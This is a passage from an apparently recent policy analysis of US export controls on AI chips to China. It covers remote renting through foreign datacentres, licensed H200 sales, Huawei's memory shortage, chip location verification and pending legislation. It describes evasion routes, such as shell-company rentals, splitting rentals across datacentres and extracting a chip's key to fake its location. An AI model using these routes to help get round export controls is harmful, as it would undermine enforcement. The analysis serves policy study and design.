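The rule depends on what the seller or operator knows about the customer. BIS expects them to investigate who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. A Chinese company can make that difficult by renting through a shell company, and Noah Tan adds that it can disguise where its engineers log in from and spread its work over several clusters. Shell companies got past supplier checks in the largest alleged smuggling cases. They are even cheaper to use for renting, because they only have to sign a contract and pass on a password, with no need for a warehouse, freight or replica servers.

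A front company that rents chips has to keep up the pretence for longer than a smuggler's front company, which can disappear once the chips are in China. The tenant has to pay every month for years and keep sending large amounts of data to and from its real users. The operator can investigate at any time and end the contract.

A customer could also rent less than 12 million TPP in each of many unconnected datacentres. It would need about 50 datacentres to replace Tencent's contract in Japan and about 1,600 to match a gigawatt-class site. Rentals this small would be enough for running finished models, but for a single large training run the customer would have to connect the sites, which could make them "linked data centers" under the rule. If the customer sets up the links itself, though, an operator might not know that its datacentre is connected to the others. Amodei's argument therefore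 partly holds for the largest clusters even when chips are rented, because a customer who has to hide its identity or split its orders faces some of the same problems of scale as a smuggler.

### Enforcement in Malaysia

Most of this work falls to companies and officials in other countries, and some have good reason not to be too thorough. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in datacentres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. According to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), the curbs put the projects that depend on Chinese demand at risk. BIS has responded by threatening import restrictions and stricter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, and Entity List designations for the companies involved.

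The first reactions suggest that at least the large operators will cooperate. The Malaysian government began preparing an advisory to datacentre operators about the newly listed companies. On 24 November 2026, the day after BIS put Speedmatrix on the Entity List, DayOne started telling its lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days. Faisal reports that it was the second landlord to do so. A company that owes money to international banks and wants to list its shares in New York cannot easily ignore American rules, but a small cloud company with local owners and no such plans may judge the risk differently.

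These reactions followed an Entity List designation, which names the company that others must avoid. Under the remote-access rule, operators have to identify such customers themselves, which is harder.

### Whether a rented chip is safer than a smuggled one

Before the rule, many people in Washington defended renting as the least bad way for Chinese companies to use American chips. The owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer at once, as Amodei argued, while a smuggled chip keeps working in China until it breaks. Renting also earns money for firms from the United States and friendly countries. If the provider is American, the government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect information from it about foreign customers abroad, so intelligence agencies might learn what Chinese developers are doing.

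Noah Tan also argues that timing matters, because the United States can cut off China's cloud access only once. The threat of doing so gives it leverage over China. If it cuts off access early, it gains a little now but has less to threaten with later, when Chinese AI may be more dangerous. A cut-off also gives Beijing another reason to develop its own chips, and it could provoke retaliation. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on its restricted lists in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that the American defence industry needs for magnets. Both sides later suspended these measures for a year.

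Those who want to restrict renting reply that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use. Jensen Huang of Nvidia partly agreed, telling the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But he did not call for a ban, and he considered remote access "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. Nvidia profits from sales to cloud companies and from any sales in China, and Huang's statement could equally support allowing both chip sales and remote use.

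He is technically right about training. A developer gets the same model from chips in Johor as from chips in Shenzhen, and keeps it after the contract ends. Cutting off a customer is useful only if it happens before the training run is finished. The new rule gives existing customers 90 days, and DayOne gave itself the same time to end Speedmatrix's contracts. Marin's run takes about three months, as would a run on the scale of Grok 4 on ByteDance's Aolani cluster. A developer that began such a run on the day the rule appeared could therefore finish or nearly finish it before anyone had to switch off the chips.

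The difference between renting chips and possessing them is greater for other uses. A company that serves customers from rented chips, or runs thousands of AI agents on them, loses that capacity as soon as it loses access, and it cannot stockpile the service in advance. Physical possession also matters for some military purposes, such as autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions, where rented chips in Malaysia would be no use over a network connection.

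Monitoring of Chinese companies' chip renting has been poor so far. In August 2026, BIS was still working out which countries they rented in. The best estimates of the total amount rented differ by a factor of three within a single study, and researchers do not know who owns the chips at the largest site outside the United States. American agencies have the strongest legal powers inside the United States, where only about an eighth of Chinese renting takes place. Foreign cloud companies have had no general duty to report their Chinese customers to the US government.

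The case for renting is therefore strongest for datacentres in the United States, where the government can order a provider to cut off a customer and can find out most about what the customer is doing. It is weakest for independent cloud companies in countries that neither monitor their customers nor want to lose them. The November rule roughly fits this pattern, since it restricts foreign datacentres but not American ones, though it does so because of the limits of BIS's legal authority. The American government has no general system for checking which Chinese companies rent chips in the United States, and it would have to build one before it could claim the advantage of closer oversight.

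## Licensed sales and Chinese-made chips

A Chinese developer that can neither smuggle nor rent enough chips could try to buy them from American companies selling under licence or from Chinese chipmakers. Either source could make premise 4 of Amodei's argument false again. In 2026 the United States approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to China, but Nvidia probably sold only about 100,000 before it stopped shipping. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, ran short of memory.

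### What the January 2026 rule allows

The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP and counts as one H100e. Blackwell chips have nearly twice the permitted TPP. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new Nvidia chip designed to fit just under the limits wouldn't qualify.

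BIS reviews an application case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, and otherwise presumes denial. One condition caps exports of a chip to China at 50% of what American customers have received of the same chip since it went on sale, measured in TPP. China could receive 880,000 chips only if American customers had received about 1.76 million. The cap rises only while Americans keep buying the chip, so it will level off as they move to newer generations. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

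Other conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them over a network. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this promise would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open model, as many Chinese developers do. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce the promise inside China.

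Before a shipment is exported, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of it in the United States. The test confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application, but it can't show where they will end up.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States first. This allows the US government to collect a 25% tariff on the sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS still refuses by default shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

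### From 3.4 million requests to about 100,000 sales

The best figures on licences come from records that Congress released in November 2026. Exporters had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

| Stage | Number of chips |
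|---|---|
| Requested | 3.4 million |
| Approved for export between December 2025 and May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Reported deliveries to mainland China by August 2026 | about 20,000 |
| Sold by Nvidia in the quarter it reported in November 2026 | roughly 100,000 |

The last figure is an estimate. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of revenue from H200 and related sales in China. At $25,000 a chip, about what H100s cost in Epoch AI's smuggling cases, that comes to 96,000 chips. Some of them may have stayed in Hong Kong.

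The approved chips would amount to about 80% of the computing power of Colossus 2, and a third more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025. No single buyer had permission to buy close to the full number. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added only after they had their licences.

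The records raise doubts about the screening. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low", yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found their offices empty. It is unclear whether BIS approved sales to them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. In response to the committee's release, Nvidia said that the process took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. An analyst at the brokerage Bernstein noted that BIS had approved only about one chip in four.

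For most of the year, however, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips.

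Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers, and told them they could ship to Hong Kong. The American rule left few alternatives, since BIS would presumably have refused to let a Chinese company own the chips in Malaysia. But Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong cannot power so many. If H200s draw as much electricity as H100s, 880,000 of them would need about 1.3 gigawatts.

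Nvidia then stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, as Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, announced on 17 November 2026. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from Chinese datacentres.

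Licensed sales could resume quickly. In August, Nvidia reportedly held around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. If Nvidia, Washington and Beijing all agreed, these chips could provide Chinese customers with almost half the computing power of Colossus 2.

### What Huawei's chips can do

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package and is about 80% as fast as an H100. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap lists the newer Ascend 950DT at one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half an H100e. Huawei improved the memory and added support for shorter numbers, so the chip runs finished models better than you would expect from this figure.

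Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, which takes more electricity. Ascend chips equivalent to a million H100s would need about 2.1 gigawatts at the Horinger site's efficiency, roughly two and a half times what the same computing power would need at Colossus 2.

Price is a bigger disadvantage. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Each card provides half an H100e, so the price is about $74,000 per H100e. Smuggled Nvidia chips seem to be much cheaper, at about $35,000 per H100e even if dealers charge double the manufacturer's price.

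Huawei does not publish its output, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. At about 0.4 H100e per die, 1.6 million dies would provide about 640,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate for two years of smuggling. But that total counts planned dies, which are of little use for AI until they are packaged with memory.

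### Why memory is the tighter limit

A stack of HBM consists of several layers of memory with thousands of vertical connections running through them, and a 910C needs eight stacks.

Stacking makes manufacturing errors more damaging because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of being good, only about 66% of eight-layer stacks (0.95⁸) and 54% of twelve-layer stacks will work. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the world's HBM. American export controls have covered HBM since December 2024, including stacks made in South Korea.

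China can already make processors in quantity, though less efficiently than TSMC. Its memory companies had a record year in 2026, but none was making HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it.

The best evidence that memory is scarcer than processors is that Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM, as Stan (2026) reports in *HBM smuggling*. A company would be unlikely to do that unless it had more processors than it had memory for. Smugglers have responded by bringing HBM through Hong Kong with the help of decoy processors. Rising prices are another sign of the shortage. Huawei's quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, and its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%.

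Huawei is trying to ease its HBM supply problem with a new design. It plans to present HBM with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins can carry more data at once. But the design won't add to supply until a factory can make it reliably and in large numbers.

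### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

In early 2026 Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the IAPS and CNAS smuggling studies, forecast that about 60% of China's new computing power that year would come from licensed H200s and 25% from Huawei, with most of the rest smuggled. The table compares this forecast with a rough estimate of what happened. The estimate assumes 100,000 licensed H200s and smuggling at Epoch AI's estimated 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year.

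| Source | Forecast | If Huawei met its plan (640,000 H100e) | If Huawei made half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 8% | 11% |
| Huawei | 25% | 52% | 36% |
| Smuggling | most of the other 15% | 39% | 53% |

The estimate leaves out AMD and the smaller Chinese chipmakers, and smuggling may have slowed since 2025. Even so, licensed chips were clearly a far smaller share than Grunewald expected. BIS approved enough to make his forecast plausible, but Beijing let few in. The shortfall probably kept up demand for smuggled chips, since a company that cannot get the H200s it has a licence for still needs computing power.

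### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Nvidia has long argued that the controls hurt the United States by creating a protected market for Huawei. In its view, Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei spends the money on developing better ones. The developers also rewrite their software for Huawei's chips, which gives them less reason to return to Nvidia. Eventually Huawei could sell to other countries too, and the United States would have lost both the market and its leverage. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He had told investors that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from 95% to zero.

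Nvidia would profit from looser controls, but the mechanism it describes is real. Huawei's customers were paying sharply higher prices in 2026, and presumably would have paid less if they could have bought H200s freely.

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. Its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* dates from 2015, seven years before the first general controls on AI chips. Stronger evidence comes from the H200 episode, when Washington offered hundreds of thousands of chips and Beijing kept most of them out of the mainland to protect its own chipmakers. This suggests that loosening the controls now would not win back the market Nvidia lost. It doesn't show what Beijing would have done without the controls, because Beijing may have refused the chips partly for fear that Washington would cut them off again.

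Chinese chipmakers are held back by a lack of the best manufacturing tools, not of money or customers. Above all, they lack the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and the Netherlands has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines that need more steps to make a comparable chip, and more of their chips are defective. If tools limit output, extra demand mostly raises prices, as happened in 2026.

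This reply is more convincing for the next few years than for the long run. High prices reward anyone who solves the HBM problem, and they fund research into Chinese tools. Selling H200s might slow that work a little, but it would give Chinese developers more computing power now. That is a bad trade for someone who, like Amodei, cares mainly about the next few years. The case for the controls also depends on keeping chipmaking tools and HBM out of China, because restrictions on finished chips barely limit what Huawei can make.

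### If either source reaches millions of H100e a year

The argument from size applies only to chips that a buyer has to hide, not to chips sold under licence or made in Chinese factories. If BIS had approved all 3.4 million requested chips and Beijing had accepted them, they would have been enough for nearly three legal gigawatt-class sites. Premises 1 to 3 could still be true, and smuggling would still be a bad way to build a frontier cluster, but Chinese developers would not need to smuggle chips to build one.

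Supply has not reached that level. On the more generous assumption about Huawei, the sources in the table add up to about 1.2 million H100e for 2026. That is roughly the capacity of one gigawatt-class site, and dozens of companies share it. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will have about 3.6 million H100e by November 2027, three times China's estimated new supply for 2026. To keep up, a Chinese developer would need millions of H100e a year for itself.

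The United States can prevent that more easily for licensed chips than for Huawei's, because BIS can stop approving sales, though it can't recall chips that have already shipped. Huawei's output depends on memory, which is much easier to smuggle than servers. A million H100e of 910Cs needs ten million HBM stacks. Each stack is about the size of a fingernail and less than a millimetre thick, so without packaging, all ten million would take up roughly one cubic metre. Bulk is therefore almost no obstacle to smuggling memory, so the controls have to work at the few factories that make it.

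## What the argument implies for the design of export controls

If the controls work because large clusters are hard to smuggle, officials do not have to stop every chip. They have to keep both the total computing power available to China and the largest cluster any one Chinese developer can use well below the American level. The 72 servers that Malaysia seized in June 2026 would hold 576 chips at the usual eight each. Even if all were Blackwells, they would add only about 0.05% to the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. Such a seizure may lead investigators to a bigger dealer, but by itself it hardly affects what China can train.

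### Measuring the gap

The obvious measure of success is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, critics complain that broad restrictions bring no "clearly defined or measurable security gains". A target for the ratio would at least give officials something to measure. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, for Freedom Frequency, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Parrack (2026) puts it at nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research group Forethought.

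China's total has four parts: Chinese-made, licensed, smuggled and rented chips. A smuggled H100 and a rented one count the same, so we can compare what closing each route would achieve. Suppose the gap is seven and China's total is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, of which about 450,000 are smuggled and 1.2 million (the middle of ChinaTalk's range) are rented. Then

gap without smuggling = 7 × 2.8 ÷ (2.8 − 0.45) ≈ 8.3

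gap without renting = 7 × 2.8 ÷ (2.8 − 1.2) ≈ 12.

Ending all renting would widen the gap about four times as much as ending all smuggling, based on these figures, which predate the November 2026 rule.

Renting matters even more for the largest cluster. Colossus 2 has 14 times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site, but less than twice that of DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent. An official who counted only chips inside China would miss the Malaysian site.

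Computing power is also an imperfect guide to who has the better models. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a sevenfold gap in computing power should be worth log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years. Freedom Frequency puts the American lead at six to nine months, about half that. Distillation probably explains part of the difference, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. Officials therefore need to track how good Chinese models are as well as how many chips China has.

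### Which tools matter most

| Tool | Route it narrows | Main cost | Who objects, or probably would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country licences | Bulk diversion through third countries | Delays for honest buyers | Chip sellers, host countries |
| Volume caps | Licensed sales | Lost revenue | Nvidia, AMD |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Renting | Lost Chinese customers | Datacentre operators |
| Reports from large buyers | Resale after delivery | Paperwork, and staff to read it | Distributors, cloud companies |
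| End-use checks | Bulk diversion | Inspectors' time | Host governments |
| Location verification | Smuggling of new chips | New software and a network of servers | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Penalties and whistleblower rewards | Front companies with many helpers | Lawsuits, some of them weak | Exporters |
| Limits on chipmaking tools and memory | Chinese-made chips | Lost sales for toolmakers | Toolmakers, Beijing |

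If export controls are judged by their effect on the gap in computing power, customer checks and country licences deserve the most attention now, because they apply to the routes that have carried the most computing power. Volume caps would become just as important if Nvidia resumed licensed sales. Limits on chipmaking tools and memory have little effect this year but could matter most by 2030. Searching parcels for small numbers of servers deserves the least attention.

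### Country licences and volume caps

A country licence lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave the seller. That makes it the best tool against a front company like the one in the Supermicro case, and since November BIS has required such licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The risk there seems real. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that servers in Indonesian and Malaysian trade data have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and ordinary servers cost far less.

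Their firm, SemiAnalysis, also says, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1 million H100e if they were all H100s, or 1.8 million if they were all Blackwell Ultras. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 for the end of 2025, though chips that arrived in 2026 may account for part of the difference. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data and does not publish all of it.

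Honest buyers suffer too. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects. A licence also works only if BIS examines the application closely, and the records of the H200 licences cast doubt on whether it does.

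Volume caps follow most directly from the aim of protecting a gap. The January 2026 rule ties exports of a chip to the amount American customers have received, regardless of how much computing power China already has. The SCALE Act, a bill supported by the House Select Committee on the CCP, would tie the limit to China's own production capacity. China could not import advanced American chips until it was mass-producing a comparable chip of its own, so imports would be allowed mainly when they added least to what China could make anyway.

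The committee also argues that, as long as memory and packaging capacity are scarce, each H200 sold to China uses parts that could have gone into a chip for an American or allied customer. If so, each sale narrows the gap by both increasing China's supply of chips and reducing the supply for the US and its allies. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it would lose these sales if they were blocked.

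### Customer checks by cloud companies

Only the cloud company can find out who is renting its chips, so any control on renting depends on the company's checks. The November rule gives foreign datacentres a reason to carry out these checks, but compliance is expensive for operators that built for Chinese demand. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

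On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software could help show that a company still has its chips. Finding out whether the tenant is a front for someone else requires other evidence, such as who pays the bills and where the data goes.

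The House Select Committee on the CCP wants BIS to cover datacentres in the United States too, by restricting what American persons may provide to Chinese customers. That would close the largest gap in the November rule. But American agencies would lose the place where they can most easily observe Chinese customers renting computing power and cut them off immediately.

### Reports from large buyers and inspections

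CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. BIS would then have a record of who should have each chip, and could trace a missing one to its last declared owner.

If the aim is to protect the gap, the reporting duty could be limited to large buyers. If BIS had required reports only from buyers who had acquired more than 5,000 chips in total, eight of the twelve alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list would have fallen below the threshold. But Supermicro's Company-1 and Megaspeed, which account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list, would have had to report. Buyers would respond by splitting their orders among more companies, so BIS would have to add up purchases by companies with the same owners.

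Reports can also be false, as Company-1's documents allegedly were, so BIS needs inspections. CNAS urged Congress to grant the White House's request to raise BIS's funding from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The $122 million increase is about the value of the chips smuggled in five days at Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025.

Inspectors should visit the largest buyers most often, and with little warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the bill for allowing merely "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date can move things beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case support the point. Surprise visits require the host government's cooperation, which is least likely in China. In a letter quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, House members say that visits to check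 on chipmaking tools there can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. Inspections of licensed H200s would probably face the same obstacles.

### How a chip can prove that it is not in China

With location verification, the chip itself supplies evidence of where it is. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
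2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which only that chip could have produced, and measures how long the reply took.

The signal has to travel in both directions, so

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of response time allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the city. It therefore cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, or on the mainland, which is farther. Replies to several servers narrow down the location, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

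The owner cannot cheat by delaying the reply or passing it through another computer, since both make the chip seem farther away. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, but a slow one cannot prove that it is inside, because the network may just be congested. Even without cheating, a chip seems more distant than it is, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the shortest path. This error matters little in Johor, which is close to Singapore. But a chip in Hanoi, less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, would have to answer a server in or near the city in under a millisecond to prove that it was outside China.

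The test also cannot show who is using a chip, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents would pass every time. It works only if the key stays secret, because a smuggler who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The test does not work on chips that lack the feature, including most of those already smuggled.

A chip that is switched off cannot respond to a location check, so BIS would have to give buyers time to install new servers. Suppose it gave them four weeks and stopped further deliveries if the chips then failed to respond. At the Supermicro scheme's known peak of $170 million a week, about $680 million of servers would still get through. That is a lot, but only slightly more than a quarter of the $2.5 billion that Company-1 bought. The main benefit of location verification is therefore speed, which officials lacked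 in the largest known cases.

CNAS recommends verifying chips' locations in software. BIS could require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they may import more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. Two weeks later, however, it decided to require tracking software abroad, which makes Foster's account more believable.

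### Penalties and rewards

Whistleblower rewards are one of the few tools that work better against large smuggling schemes than small ones, because large schemes need more people. If each person who knows about a scheme has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody reports it is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred.

CNAS wants Congress to copy the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme for informants. The Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and has paid them over $2.2 billion since 2011. CNAS thinks several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. At the same rates, an informant in such a case would receive at least $20 million, enough to tempt most warehouse or sales staff to report smuggling. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill for such a programme in April 2025.

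CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Exporters would have to defend themselves against some weak cases. Penalties also do little to deter a buyer in China with no assets elsewhere, so they mainly affect manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies that have assets at risk.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

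The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December to include it. The text, released on 8 December, contains new requirements for companies to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted but could that week.

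How much the act achieves will depend on the Commerce Department. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the department choose among several methods, including location signals and on-site audits. The department has up to a year to impose the requirement and must do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". According to Newsroom America, the options include statements by the companies themselves. Such statements would have done little in the Supermicro case, where the buyer allegedly lied.

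The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to chips as it controls exports. It was not yet law in early December, and Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation still to come. But the defence bill contains a similar provision. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. That would give part of the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to withdraw. Faisal describes the provision as aimed at datacentres overseas. If so, Chinese companies could still rent chips in the United States.

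The defence bill includes two other measures on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools and give them 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, instead of facing a complete ban. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

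*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the Trump administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now said it was in favour. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected when the three measures entered the defence bill in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains.

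### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how the gap between American and Chinese computing power might develop under two American policies. The estimate compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent computing power through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production.

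| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under the transactional policy, the gap peaks in 2027 and then shrinks even if Chinese production does badly. Strict enforcement raises the 2027 gap from 6 to 12, but its effect after that depends mainly on how much Chinese factories produce.

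If the American total is the same in every case, the transactional policy leaves China in 2030 with 20% of the American level after slow expansion of Chinese production and 33% after fast expansion. Strict enforcement leaves it with 6% after slow expansion and 20% after fast expansion. Strict enforcement therefore lowers China's level by 13 or 14 percentage points, and fast expansion raises it by about the same amount under either policy. By 2030, keeping tools and memory from Chinese chipmakers could matter as much as all the controls on finished chips and renting combined. If the United States enforced those controls strictly but let Chinese production expand fast, the gap would be fivefold, the same as under a transactional policy with slow expansion.

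China has been stocking up on chipmaking tools for years. It spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the major foreign toolmakers, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Its share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet machines, the older kind that China is still allowed to buy, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. These purchases make the MATCH Act more important than it might seem in a debate about smuggling.

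Rhodium Group thinks neither policy can be coherent unless Washington first closes the smuggling and unregulated renting routes. A deal that makes Chinese companies rent from American providers gives Washington little leverage if those companies can get the same chips elsewhere. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the administration from committing to either.

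### Whether a leaky control is worth having

Export controls can keep out most of the chips China would otherwise buy, even when smuggling is widespread. Exporters asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China, mostly of the H200's class, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025. If all the requested chips had arrived, counted as one H100e each, China's total would have risen from 2.8 million to 6.2 million H100e, and a sevenfold gap would have shrunk to about threefold. Beijing turned many of the chips away, so the controls were only part of the reason they stayed out.

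Chinese chips are also a poor substitute for the ones the controls keep out. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. As long as Chinese developers have to rely on domestic chips, they can do less with the same number of chips.

Opponents can reply that a sevenfold gap in computing power has produced a lead of only six to nine months, while the controls do considerable harm to the United States. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that American companies lose sales, spend money on compliance, and lose customers to foreign competitors in countries with weaker rules. American officials also know less about black-market sales than they would about legal ones. And if the controls help Huawei in the long run, as Nvidia maintains, the United States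 may permanently give up a market for a temporary lead.

In a related argument, The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites DeepSeek as evidence that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient. But as Amodei pointed out, developers with more chips gain from the same methods, so DeepSeek is better evidence that the controls have limits than that they backfire.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months or years matters. Nobody has measured what the American lead would be without the controls, so defenders cannot prove that the benefits outweigh the harms. Judging by the figures, abandoning the controls would probably narrow the gap a good deal, even with smuggling at its present level. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive therefore have a strong reason to keep the imperfect controls and fix their largest weaknesses.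 Those who expect slower progress have more reason to worry about how competitive Huawei will be in 2035.

### Controls as a condition for slowing down

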